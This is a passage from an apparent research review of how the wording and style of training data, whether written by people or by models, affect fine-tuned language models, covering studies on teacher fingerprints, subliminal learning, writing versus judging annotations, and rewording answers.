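They also examined twelve public models that descend from two students of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Other groups had trained the students further, mostly with rewards and without any new text from R1. The method still picked R1 out of ten candidates for all twelve models, but not for the two models the students had started from. This agrees with the theory of reward training, in which a habit that the reward neither favours nor penalises stays about as common as before.

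The patterns did not always stay equally strong. On one set of mathematics problems, 7 of the 12 descendants resembled R1 more than the student they came from, but only 3 did on another set. Jang and colleagues found that further supervised fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify. New demonstrations can evidently replace an old writer's patterns, at least as far as these methods can detect.

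These experiments are limited as evidence about style. A teacher model's part-of-speech sequences can reflect how it solves a problem as well as how it phrases the solution, particularly in mathematics. A single model also writes more consistently than a group of annotators, so a student model trained on text from forty people would probably have a much weaker signature.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

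Some experiments suggest that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, an effect known as *subliminal learning*. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes. Another language model checked that each paraphrase kept the original meaning, and the researchers removed any that contained words related to the animal.

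They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and asked it about its favourite animal. They trained a comparison copy on paraphrases from a model that had not been told to love anything. The copy whose teacher was told to love dolphins named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison copy. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 points for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. Even when the teacher had to paraphrase insults about dolphins, its student named dolphins 18.1 points more often.

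The sentences had fixed meanings, so the preference apparently passed through the choice of wording. Gisler and colleagues read paraphrases that a second checking model had flagged, and found nine by the animal-loving teachers that softened or reversed an insult. They did not have people check the paraphrases systematically, and they acknowledge that slight differences in meaning may have remained. If the result holds, wording can carry information about its writer that someone reading the data would not notice. But the student picked up a preference about animals rather than a writing style, and the teacher and student were copies of the same model.

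The effect may also depend on details of the training. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the teachers wrote sequences of numbers, and the students were mainly versions of Qwen and Gemma. LoRA is a common method of training adapters, whose *rank* limits how complex their changes can be. Preferences passed from teacher to student most strongly at intermediate ranks, and not at all when the researchers trained every weight.

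They also depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A student with a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The model's rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues did not test paraphrases, so their results don't refute the dolphin experiment. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it's unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

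Subliminal learning therefore provides little evidence about annotators' style. It has been shown mostly where the teacher and student are the same model, and a human writer is not a copy of the model trained on the writing. The sentence patterns that Jang and colleagues traced are a closer comparison, because those patterns passed between different families of models and a student could learn them by reproducing its training text.

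## Experiments that collect the same data by writing and by judging

Changing the instructions or replacing the writer still leaves somebody composing the text. Two groups of researchers instead collected data for the same task twice, once by having workers write text and once by having them judge existing text. The judged data produced a better model than the written data in one experiment and a worse one in the other.

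### Paraphrasing questions or matching them

*Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* (Herzig and Berant, 2019) addresses *semantic parsing*, the task of turning an ordinary question into a formal query that a database can run. Developers often get training data by having software generate thousands of queries, each with a stilted English description. Workers then rewrite the descriptions in natural English to produce pairs of questions and queries.

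For the judging version, Herzig and Berant started from real questions that had no queries attached. A model picked the five machine-made descriptions most similar to each question, and a worker chose the one with the same meaning, or none. The model learned from these choices and proposed new candidates for the questions still without a match. This continued until a round produced no new matches.

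| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Software | river that traverses california and that has the largest length |
| Worker who paraphrased it | What river that traverses California has the largest length? |
| Real question | What is the longest river in California? |

The worker's paraphrase is correct, but it keeps "traverses" and "has the largest length", which few people would say. A parser trained on such paraphrases learns to parse the workers' English rather than the users'.

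The real questions came from two existing datasets, GeoQuery (on US geography) and Scholar (on academic papers). The table shows how often each parser's query returned the right answer to real questions kept out of training.

| Training data | GeoQuery | Scholar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by crowd workers | 61.9 | 40.8 | 51.3 |
| Matches picked by crowd workers | 72.0 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
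| Matches picked by a simulated perfect judge | 79.1 | 72.5 | 75.8 |
| Paraphrases by graduate students, using the right queries | 77.7 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Real questions with their correct queries | 86.3 | 83.4 | 84.9 |

Judging raised average accuracy from 51.3% to 70.6%. Every parser scored above 80% on held-out examples of the kind it was trained on, so a test made of workers' paraphrases would have hidden the difference.

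The 19-point gain reflects content as well as style, because the paraphrased questions covered different things from the real ones. In GeoQuery, 55% of the machine-made queries involved a negation, such as a state with no rivers, compared with 1% of the real ones. The machine-made queries also left out some types of real question. The parser trained on paraphrases correctly answered 79% of GeoQuery questions whose type appeared in its training data and 11% of those whose type did not.

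To isolate the effect of wording, Herzig and Berant took the correct queries for the real questions, generated the stilted descriptions for them, and had 12 graduate students in language processing paraphrase the descriptions. They told the students to depart clearly from the original wording, and corrected typos afterwards. The resulting training data matched the real questions in meaning and differed only in wording. Accuracy still fell by 8.6 points on GeoQuery and 9.9 on Scholar. When the parser used an older way of representing words that ignores their context, accuracy fell by 13.3 and 11.0 points, so better language models reduce the loss but don't eliminate it.

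This control is strong evidence that writers' phrasing can harm a model even when the writers are careful and know what to avoid. It also shows that phrasing accounts for only about 9 of the 33 points that separate the crowd workers' paraphrases from the real data. Most of the rest probably comes from the unrealistic selection of queries, though crowd workers may also have written worse paraphrases than the students.

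The parser trained on the students' paraphrases was even better than the one trained on the crowd workers' matches, and about as good as the one trained on the perfect judge's matches. Much of the advantage of judging therefore came from starting with questions people really ask. However, a developer could not just copy the students' procedure, because someone must first find the correct queries for the real questions, which is what the judges were doing.

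### Writing sentence pairs or labelling them

*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020) compares writing and judging as ways to collect natural language inference data. In the writing version, workers followed the MultiNLI procedure, with premises from news articles in one dataset and from Wikipedia in another.

In the judging version, workers chose the label for a pair of sentences that software had put together. For two datasets, the software searched the news or Wikipedia for similar sentences. For a third, it took matching sentences from Wikipedia in English and another language, such as German or Japanese, and translated the foreign one into English.

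The researchers spent the same amount on each dataset drawn from the same source and aimed to pay $15 an hour. The table compares their costs with those of the semantic parsing experiment.

| Study and source | Task | Pay per item | Items | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herzig and Berant, both datasets | Write a paraphrase | $0.06 | 7,140 | $515 |
| Herzig and Berant, both datasets | Pick a match | $0.05 | 2,594 | $155 |
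| Vania and colleagues, news | Write a hypothesis | $0.40 | about 3,000 | $1,791 |
| Vania and colleagues, news | Label a pair | $0.175 | about 6,900 | $1,791 |
| Vania and colleagues, Wikipedia | Write a hypothesis | $0.30 | about 3,000 | $1,445 |
| Vania and colleagues, Wikipedia | Label a pair (each of two datasets) | $0.15 | about 6,400 | $1,445 |

At $15 an hour, these rates pay for 72 to 96 seconds to write a hypothesis and 36 to 42 seconds to label a pair, so judging was about twice as fast. In the parsing experiment, judging cost almost as much per item as writing, and the saving came from needing fewer items.

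Training on twice as many examples did not produce better models. Vania and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on each dataset, and on a MultiNLI sample about as large as the written datasets, then tested each model on the test sets of all the other datasets.

| Trained on | Written news | Written Wikipedia | Similar news | Similar Wikipedia | Translated Wikipedia | MultiNLI | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
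| MultiNLI sample | 79.0 | 61.3 | 76.7 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 83.9 | 56.2 |
| Written news | 79.4 | 76.1 | 57.5 | 61.6 | 58.1 | 83.1 | 56.6 |
| Written Wikipedia | 77.0 | 74.2 | 58.5 | 62.0 | 61.3 | 54.0 | 53.6 |
| Similar news | 53.3 | 56.0 | 65.8 | 59.8 | 66.2 | 79.5 | 52.8 |
| Similar Wikipedia | 62.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 53.8 |
| Translated Wikipedia | 48.5 | 54.9 | 60.7 | 58.1 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 48.7 |

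The averages include three sets from Adversarial NLI, whose writers tried to fool existing models, and every model scored close to chance on those. For news, the written data gave results 3.8 points better on average. For Wikipedia, the written data and the similar pairs gave similar results, and only the translated pairs did clearly worse. The five new test sets contain fewer than 240 examples each, so differences of a few points on any one of them mean little.

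The researchers also tested whether training on each dataset first helped a model learn five other language tasks. Compared with skipping this step, RoBERTa's average score rose by 0.3 points with written news and fell by 0.5 with written Wikipedia. It fell by 3.7 to 5.3 points with the three judged datasets. More than half of the largest fall came from a single task, which tests what a pronoun refers to. With BERT, all five datasets raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points, so the choice of method made no real difference.

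Judges also agreed slightly less about the pairs that software had found than about the written ones. On the test sets, an individual label matched the majority 73% to 74% of the time for the found pairs and 76% to 79% for the written pairs. The figure for MultiNLI is 89%, which Vania and colleagues attribute to a different group of workers.

They concluded that writing was still the best option known for this kind of data. Their results support that for news and for RoBERTa, but the evidence is weaker for Wikipedia and for BERT.

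### Which cues each method left

One reason to prefer judging was that it might avoid the cues writers leave in hypotheses. The next table shows how accurate hypothesis-only classifiers are on each dataset's own test set, and how many of the distinct words in a training pair appear in both sentences.

| Dataset | Majority baseline | Hypothesis only | Shared words: entailment | Contradiction | Neutral |
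|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written news | 38.1 | 47.8 | 23.5% | 18.4% | 18.1% |
| Written Wikipedia | 35.5 | 32.1 | 31.2% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| Similar news | 44.3 | 38.8 | 46.6% | 21.8% | 23.0% |
| Similar Wikipedia | 45.0 | 44.6 | 52.7% | 31.7% | 29.7% |
| Translated Wikipedia | 40.5 | 32.4 | 41.3% | 20.0% | 24.6% |

Only the classifier trained on written news beat the majority baseline. This may not be a success for judging, because the classifier trained on written Wikipedia failed too. Its accuracy on each of the five new test sets equals the share of contradictions in that set, so it apparently answered "contradiction" every time. Written Wikipedia did contain cues, and "never" was even more typical of contradictions there than in written news. But the training data were probably too small for the classifier to learn them, as with SICK, and this may also partly explain the low scores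 for the judged datasets.

The judged pairs had their own cue, word overlap. In the similar news pairs, the two sentences shared 47% of their words when the label was entailment and about 22% otherwise. In the written news pairs, the gap was only about five percentage points. A model trained on the judged pairs could do well by counting shared words, and a hypothesis-only test cannot detect this.

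The words typical of each label also changed. In similar Wikipedia pairs, "census", "population" and "2010" pointed to contradiction, perhaps because the software often paired figures for different towns. These words reflect what Wikipedia contains and how the software searched it, not anyone's writing style.

### Why the results differ

A plausible explanation is that judging helps when good natural text already exists, and otherwise brings in the flaws of whatever method produced the candidates. Herzig and Berant had real questions of the kind their parser was meant to answer, whereas Vania and colleagues had real sentences but no natural supply of sentence pairs. Two sentences chosen at random are nearly always unrelated, so the software paired sentences that shared words, names and subjects. The pairs that shared the most were often nearly identical and therefore entailments.

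Some of the other pairs hardly made sense as tests of inference. In one pair, the premise describes a plant's flowers as spherical and pale yellow to white, and the hypothesis describes flowers that are funnel-shaped and pink to white. The worker labelled this a contradiction, although the sentences may well be about two different plants.

The results also depend on the test set. In the parsing experiment, the test questions came from the same source as the questions people judged, which favoured judging. In the inference experiment, each method did best on test sets collected the same way. Models trained on written data averaged 77% on the two written test sets, against 56% for models trained on judged pairs. On the three judged test sets, models trained on judged pairs led by 64% to 60%. The parsing result is still more useful to a developer, because a parser has to answer real questions,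 whereas neither kind of sentence pair is clearly more representative of real use.

Results on SWAG, a multiple-choice test, support the second half of the explanation. Each question gives a caption from a video and four possible next sentences. The right one is the actual next caption. A language model wrote the wrong ones, and people removed any that seemed realistic. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) reports that BERT chose the right ending 86.7% of the time with the first caption and 74.8% without it, where guessing gives 25%. Even with no caption and the words of each ending in random order, it scored 60.4%. The human check ensured that the wrong endings were wrong, but it didn't remove the model's style from them.

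Zellers and colleagues then changed the generator, the program that wrote the candidate endings. They repeatedly trained BERT to spot the machine-written endings and replaced the ones it spotted easily. With the original generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%. With GPT, a stronger language model, it dropped below 30%. This is good evidence that the cues came from the generator. The same concern applies when people compare two answers by a chat model.

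However, natural text alone is not enough. One widely used dataset consists of pairs of real questions from Quora, labelled by whether the two ask the same thing. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) predicted these labels using only how often each question appeared in the dataset and how many other questions had been compared with both. This gave 79.6% accuracy, against a majority baseline of 50%. A neural network that used the questions' text reached 82.6%.

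The cause was probably the way Quora chose the pairs. Its first sample contained too many duplicates, so it added pairs of merely related questions, and many of these questions may have appeared only once or twice. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the text partly learned this pattern. When they paired questions with identical copies, the model gave lower scores to questions that were rare in the dataset. The same counts barely beat the baseline on SNLI (36.6% against 33.7%) and fell below it on MultiNLI.

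Judging therefore works well when both the text and the selection of what people judge resemble what the model will receive in use. Herzig and Berant came close to this, since their judges found matches for 89% of the real questions, so few questions were dropped.

### Giving writers text to edit

A compromise between writing and judging is to give writers some text to start from. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) had 19 professional annotators produce inference examples under five procedures, with 8,500 examples from each. The first was the MultiNLI procedure, in which annotators read a one-sentence premise and fill in empty boxes. The second used a whole paragraph as the premise. The next two started annotators with text already in the boxes, which they could edit or delete. One used a copy of the premise,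 and the other used a similar sentence from Wikipedia.

In the fifth, annotators saw two similar premises and wrote one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. This produced no neutral examples, so its hypothesis-only score cannot be compared with the others.

| Procedure | Hypothesis only | Both sentences | RoBERTa on other tasks | XLNet on other tasks |
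|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inference training | – | – | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Empty boxes | 57.9 | 84.8 | 72.2 | 67.7 |
| Paragraph as premise | 48.3 | 78.3 | 70.3 | 67.3 |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4 | 82.9 | 69.6 | 67.0 |
| Edit a similar sentence | 45.1 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Two contrasting premises | – | – | 69.2 | 66.3 |

Editing removed many of the cues. When writers edited a copy of the premise instead of filling an empty box, hypothesis-only accuracy fell from 57.9% to 40.4%, not far above chance. Accuracy with both sentences fell by only two points, so noisier labels cannot explain most of the drop. In the empty-box data, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions. Editing the premise largely removed this link between negation and contradiction, and no equally strong cue replaced it.

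But the cleaner data did not give better models. The last two columns show average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, for models first trained on each dataset. The plain procedure scored highest with both RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model, even though many annotators had already worked on it and received feedback before they started the alternatives. The margins are small for XLNet, and a good part of RoBERTa's comes from the same pronoun task that strongly affected the results of Vania and colleagues.

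Editing did not save time either, since every procedure took three to four minutes per premise. Bowman and colleagues suggest that writing from scratch encourages a kind of creativity that is useful for training, and call the artefacts "a tolerable side-effect". That is a reasonable view for training data meant to prepare a model for other tasks. They add that the edited versions might suit test data, where a cue directly inflates the score.

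The *KLUE* (2021) team, which built a set of language tests for Korean, also had workers write sentences from scratch, despite knowing about the artefacts. They told workers to write sentences of similar length for all three labels, avoid repeating particular words, and vary how they made each sentence true or false.

### A model writes and people review

In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, write examples and had people judge them. They started with the quarter of MultiNLI whose labels a model had predicted least consistently during training. For each of these examples, they found four others with the same label and similar reasoning, then showed all five to GPT-3, which wrote new examples on the same pattern. In one case, given a statement that each part has a 5% chance of being free of defects, GPT-3 wrote one about 1% of seats being vacant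 and 99% occupied.

Software then removed obvious failures, including 79,278 examples whose premise and hypothesis were identical, and kept the half that seemed hardest for the trained model. Two workers reviewed each remaining example. They could revise or discard it, and otherwise chose its label. Workers revised only 3.54% of the 107,885 examples in the final dataset.

Generating the text cost $678. The workers received $0.12 per review, so two reviews of 118,724 examples cost about $28,500, or 26 cents for each example that stayed in the dataset. That is close to the 30 to 40 cents that Vania and colleagues paid for a written hypothesis, so the reviews used up most of the saving from not paying people to write the examples.

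RoBERTa did better on all eight outside tests when trained on WANLI than on MultiNLI, which is almost four times as large. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, which tests whether a model relies on shared words, and from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI. Accuracy on MultiNLI's own development set fell from 90% to 80%. Training on WANLI also worked better than training on MultiNLI subsets of the same size, including one of the hardest examples, so choosing difficult examples does not fully explain the gain.

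Hypothesis-only accuracy was 41.6% on WANLI, compared with 49.6% on an equally large part of MultiNLI. But in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, language models that followed the original SNLI instructions left stronger cues than people had, so using a model as the writer does not guarantee weaker cues. WANLI's varied examples and filtering probably helped, though the two studies used different classifiers.

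Using GPT-3 as the writer introduced new biases into WANLI. A classifier that saw only the premise scored 42.9%, whereas MultiNLI's premises can't be used to predict the label because each appears with all three labels. The words "second" and "was" also predicted labels, for no obvious reason. GPT-3 was poor at writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the data. The United States accounted for 46% of the places mentioned, compared with 26% in MultiNLI.

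In trials, reviewers who revised freely often simplified the examples and reintroduced the familiar artefacts. Liu and colleagues therefore asked for minimal changes and kept a revision only if both reviewers had revised the example.

When two workers chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. They had relabelled 80 such examples themselves and agreed with each other on only 49%, which suggests that many of the sentences were ambiguous. For example, if crime has fallen by "almost half", it is unclear whether it has fallen by half. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) tested this directly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement between people was 0.12 on ambiguous inference examples and 0.67 after the researchers rewrote them to have one meaning. Low agreement among judges can therefore come from ambiguous text rather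 than careless work.

A later study found a much smaller advantage for WANLI. *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models* (Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) tested models on TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets about whether one text is factually consistent with another. It also introduced GNLI, a dataset for which language models wrote the premises, hypotheses and labels, with no human review of the training data. The table shows how well T5 models of three sizes ranked consistent texts above inconsistent ones. A score of 50 is no better than guessing.

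| Training data | Examples | Small | Large | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 392,000 | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial NLI | 162,000 | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| GNLI | 671,000 | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

WANLI beat MultiNLI by 0.9 to 1.9 points, and Adversarial NLI beat WANLI at the middle size. WANLI's result is still good for a quarter of the data, but the large gains on tests such as HANS evidently don't carry over to every use.

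GNLI did better than WANLI at all three sizes, even though only 80% of its labels in a sample matched the majority vote of three human judges. But GNLI is also more than six times as large as WANLI and covers 38 kinds of text, so the comparison doesn't show that human review is useless. Both projects still relied on human writers. Hosseini and colleagues trained GNLI's hypothesis generator on MultiNLI, and GPT-3 copied patterns from MultiNLI examples to generate WANLI.

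## Experiments that change the style of fine-tuning answers

Researchers can measure how the wording of demonstrations affects a model by rewriting the same answers in another style and training a model on each version.

### Human answers, reworded answers and a model's own

In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) took coding questions from Stack Exchange and general questions from LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that experts had curated for consistent style. They paired each question with three answers. A person wrote the first, and a chat model reworded that answer for the second without changing its meaning. The model wrote the third from the question alone.

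One question is why FIFA opposes instant replay in football. The human answer lists reasons in short statements, including that uncertainty is part of the game and that football is global. The reworded answer keeps these reasons but links them with phrases like "one of the main concerns" and "additionally". The model's own answer uses similar linking phrases, but some of its reasons are different, such as the rule changes that replay would require.

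Li and colleagues separate two aspects of style. *Linguistic form* covers function words such as "the" and "however", sentence structure, punctuation and layout. One of their six measures of it is the number of distinct function words in an answer divided by the total number. *Instructional surprisal* is how unexpected an answer's content is for the question. Asked about sorting algorithms, GPT-3.5 always suggested the usual ones, while people sometimes chose an oddity such as Stooge sort. The measure here is *perplexity*, calculated with the language model Llama 3 8B:

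perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | question, earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the answer. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. For both aspects, a set of answers is consistent if the measure varies little from answer to answer.

The researchers kept only questions for which the reworded answers were about as surprising as the human ones, which left 944 coding questions and 407 general ones. They fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B on the coding set and Llama 3 8B on the general set. The coding score is the percentage of new problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over four programming languages. The win rate is how often another language model, Llama 3 70B, chose the fine-tuned model's answer over GPT-4's, adjusted for length. GPT-4 also rated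 the correctness of 100 training answers from each set.

| Training answers | Coding: variation in function words | Coding: correctness | Coding: solved (%) | General: variation in surprisal | General: correctness | General: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 24.2 | 3.70 | 26.56 | 1.53 | 4.14 | 1.93 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded | 8.2 | 3.70 | 29.82 | 1.52 | 4.00 | 3.64 |
| GPT-3.5, its own | 8.1 | 3.45 | 31.00 | 0.64 | 4.16 | 5.67 |
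| Llama 2 13B, reworded | 7.5 | 2.68 | 26.61 | 1.19 | 3.89 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2 13B, its own | 8.9 | 1.70 | 26.42 | 0.38 | 3.48 | 6.22 |

With GPT-3.5 as the writer, rewording raised the coding score by 3.3 points and nearly doubled the win rate. Li and colleagues conclude that, among answers of similar quality, a more consistent style produces a better model.

### How much of this is style

The win rates are the weaker evidence, because the judge is a language model and may favour answers that sound like one. Llama 2 13B's own answers were the least correct of the five sets in the table, yet training on them gave the highest win rate. The judge agreed with people 67.5% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with each other, but it could still prefer the style of related models.

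The coding scores avoid this problem because they come from running the code. Llama 2 13B's answers were as consistent as GPT-3.5's but much less correct, and they worked no better as training data than the human answers. Their consistent style apparently made up for some incorrect code but gave no further benefit.

Rewording may also have improved the answers. GPT-4 rated the human and reworded coding answers equally correct, but the reworded ones slightly more helpful (3.44 against 3.29). For the general questions, it rated the reworded answers slightly lower for both correctness and helpfulness, so higher quality is unlikely to explain that gain.

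The amount of data matters too. When Li and colleagues used all 10,000 coding questions without the filter, training on human answers and on reworded answers gave practically the same score (31.65% and 31.66%), while training on GPT-3.5's own answers gave 35.11%. The linguistic form of GPT-3.5's answers was hardly more consistent than that of the reworded ones, so their advantage must come mainly from something else, such as their content.

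Varied form therefore seems to do the most harm when there are few training examples. CodeLlama-7B solved 23.45% of the Python problems after training on the 944 human answers and 28.58% after training on the reworded ones. A public leaderboard lists the model at 29.98% without fine-tuning. If that figure is comparable, training on the human answers made the model worse at Python, and rewording them recovered most of the loss.

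A more basic limit is that the experiment changes both who wrote the answers and how much the answers vary. Nobody tested answers by one person with a steady style, so we can't tell whether the models benefited from uniform answers or from answers that resembled their own writing.

In a further test, Li and colleagues trained a program, also called SCAR, to pick out consistent answers and applied it to 10,000 human answers from the Dolly dataset. Training on the 1,000 it ranked highest gave a win rate of 2.67%, compared with 2.34% for all 10,000. Applying it to 10,000 model-written answers from several sources raised the win rate from 3.64% to 6.61%. Selecting consistent human answers therefore recovered little of the difference between human and model-written data. Because the program had learned to rank GPT-3.5's answers above people's, it probably chose human answers that resembled GPT-3.5's.

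These results fit Meta's complaint in *Llama 2* that annotators write too differently from one another. They show that varied style is a disadvantage, but they don't show that a model copied any particular person's style.

### Training on familiar wording

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) propose in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* that a model learns better from answers to which it already assigns high probability. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B on up to 1,000 questions from each of five reasoning and coding datasets, with answers written by people or GPT-4.

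| Accuracy (%) on | Mistral, human answers | Mistral, GPT-4 answers | Llama 2, human answers | Llama 2, GPT-4 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.4 | 59.7 | 36.4 | 42.8 |
| MATH (algebra) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| HumanEval (code) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 14.6 | 15.9 |
| MBPP (code) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 20.0 | 20.2 |

Training on GPT-4's answers gave better results in all ten comparisons, though only slightly in some. The answers also had much lower perplexity for the models in training. But GPT-4 tends to explain its steps more fully than people do, and that alone might help. To check, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4 for even more detailed solutions to the algebra problems. These were over a third longer, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 30.2% to 23.9%.

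They then had GPT-4 paraphrase its own answers and compared a low-perplexity set, whose wording was more familiar to the model, with a high-perplexity set. The writer and the intended content were the same, so this is a cleaner test of wording than a comparison with human answers. Mistral scored 60.0% on GSM8K with the more familiar wording and 54.7% with the less familiar one. On algebra the scores were 30.3% and 23.1%, but on ECQA they differed by only two points. An unusual paraphrase may also be clumsier or contain more mistakes, so familiarity may not explain the whole difference.

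In another experiment, Mistral reworded the human answers itself, without a stronger model, and the researchers kept those that still reached the right result. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 43.4% to 51.0%, even though only 73.7% of the reworded answers passed the check. For algebra only 24% passed, so the researchers trained a second model on the original human answers to the same 240 or so problems. Mistral scored 19.6% with its own wording and 17.4% with the human wording. This gain is small, but a better teacher or easier problems can't explain it.

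Unfamiliar answers can also damage skills the model already has. Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before training, 26.4% after training on human answers to the algebra problems, and 55.3% after training on GPT-4's answers to the same problems. *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) cites other recent work that links such forgetting to demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability.

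### Later tests of the same idea

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did nearly the same work with other models. They had Gemma 2 27B reword human solutions, instructing it to keep them correct and add no detail. The model also wrote its own solutions, which the researchers divided by whether the final answer or code passed an automatic check.

| Model and task | Human (%) | Human, reworded (%) | Model-written, passed (%) | Model-written, failed (%) |
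|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, mathematics | 17 | 20 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 30 | 37 | 34 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B, code | 22 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 40 | 45 | 49 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, code | 28 | 46 | 47 | 45 |

Rewording helped in all five cases. Even solutions that failed the check worked better as training data than correct human ones, apparently because much of their reasoning was sound. When the researchers read ten of Gemma's failed mathematics solutions, they found only minor problems in six. Of ten that passed, four were fundamentally flawed but still reached the right answer.

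Familiar wording did not make up for thoroughly bad content. The smallest Gemma model scored 8% after training on solutions with invented formulas and false lemmas, less than half its score after training on human solutions, even though the flawed solutions were more predictable to the model than the human ones. When only a quarter of the solutions were of this kind and the rest had correct answers, the model scored 18%, a point above its score with human solutions.

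Some of the differences in the table are small for tests of 500 mathematics problems and 200 coding tasks, and each figure is the best test score reached at any point in training. Familiarity also probably does not explain all of the gain from rewording, because rewording the mathematics solutions lowered perplexity only from 3.996 to 3.873. Either perplexity is a poor measure of what makes an answer easy to learn, or rewording changed something else, such as how clearly the steps follow one another.

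A study of legal summaries found that fine-tuning on human writing can make a more capable model perform worse. Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026), in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen3 on summaries of the same 1,000 Canadian legal opinions. Legal experts wrote one set of summaries, and two language models each wrote another. The table shows the percentage of important arguments that the fine-tuned models included in their summaries of new opinions.

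| Training summaries | Qwen3 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 52.2 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| By experts | 59.9 | 59.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| By GPT-5-mini | 55.3 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 74.1 |
| By Qwen3-14B | 62.1 | 71.7 | 74.4 | 78.1 |

The experts' summaries greatly improved the smallest model but lowered the largest one's score by 13 points. GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-14B themselves scored almost the same on this measure (74.2% and 73.8%), but Qwen3-14B was the better teacher for models of every size. Elaraby and colleagues suspect that this is partly because its writing is closer to that of the other Qwen3 models.

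Style may not be the only reason the experts' summaries did badly. The researchers shortened the training opinions to 4,096 tokens, so some expert summaries may have covered passages that were cut. Training on those summaries would teach a model to write things that aren't in the text it is given.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) fine-tunes a model on its own solutions where they are correct. Where a solution is wrong, the method guides the model through a second attempt, and uses the expert's solution only if that attempt also fails. This improved results on five mathematics tests compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

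### Limits of familiar and uniform answers

*Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that models trained on the written reasoning of several teachers did better with moderately surprising reasoning than with the most predictable or very surprising reasoning. The most predictable reasoning did not improve their performance, presumably because a model has little to learn from text that it could almost have written itself. Very surprising reasoning also worked badly.

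The case for uniform answers also has limits, because more varied wording can produce better models. In *From Macro to Micro*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) built training sets of equal size that differed in how many distinct words their answers contained. From the least to the most varied set, the fitted score rose by about 5 points with 10,000 examples and 10 points with 30,000, on a scale where 50 means a tie with a reference model.

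This contradicts the *SCAR* results less directly than it seems to. The two findings are compatible if varied content helps a model while varied form makes the content harder to learn. The researchers counted words of medium frequency, which mostly carry meaning, so a more varied set probably covered more subjects. One language model wrote all the answers, so much of the linguistic form may have stayed the same. The same model also judged the results, so its stylistic preferences may have affected the findings.

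*Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) reports that models trained on several different answers to each prompt predicted a set of reference answers better than models trained on one answer per prompt. Near-duplicate answers helped much less. This comparison measures how well a model matches a range of possible answers, including the writers' habits, but not how good the model's own answers are.

*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models supplied the answers, prompts written by people worked better than prompts written by models. The studies above therefore don't show that people should stop writing training data altogether.

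### Targets by a single writer

None of the experiments so far tests whether a model picks up one person's style from long texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuned 30 copies of GPT-4o, each on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, used GPT-4o to describe what happens in each, and trained the models to write the excerpts from the descriptions. The descriptions supplied most of the content, so each model had to learn its author's way of telling it.

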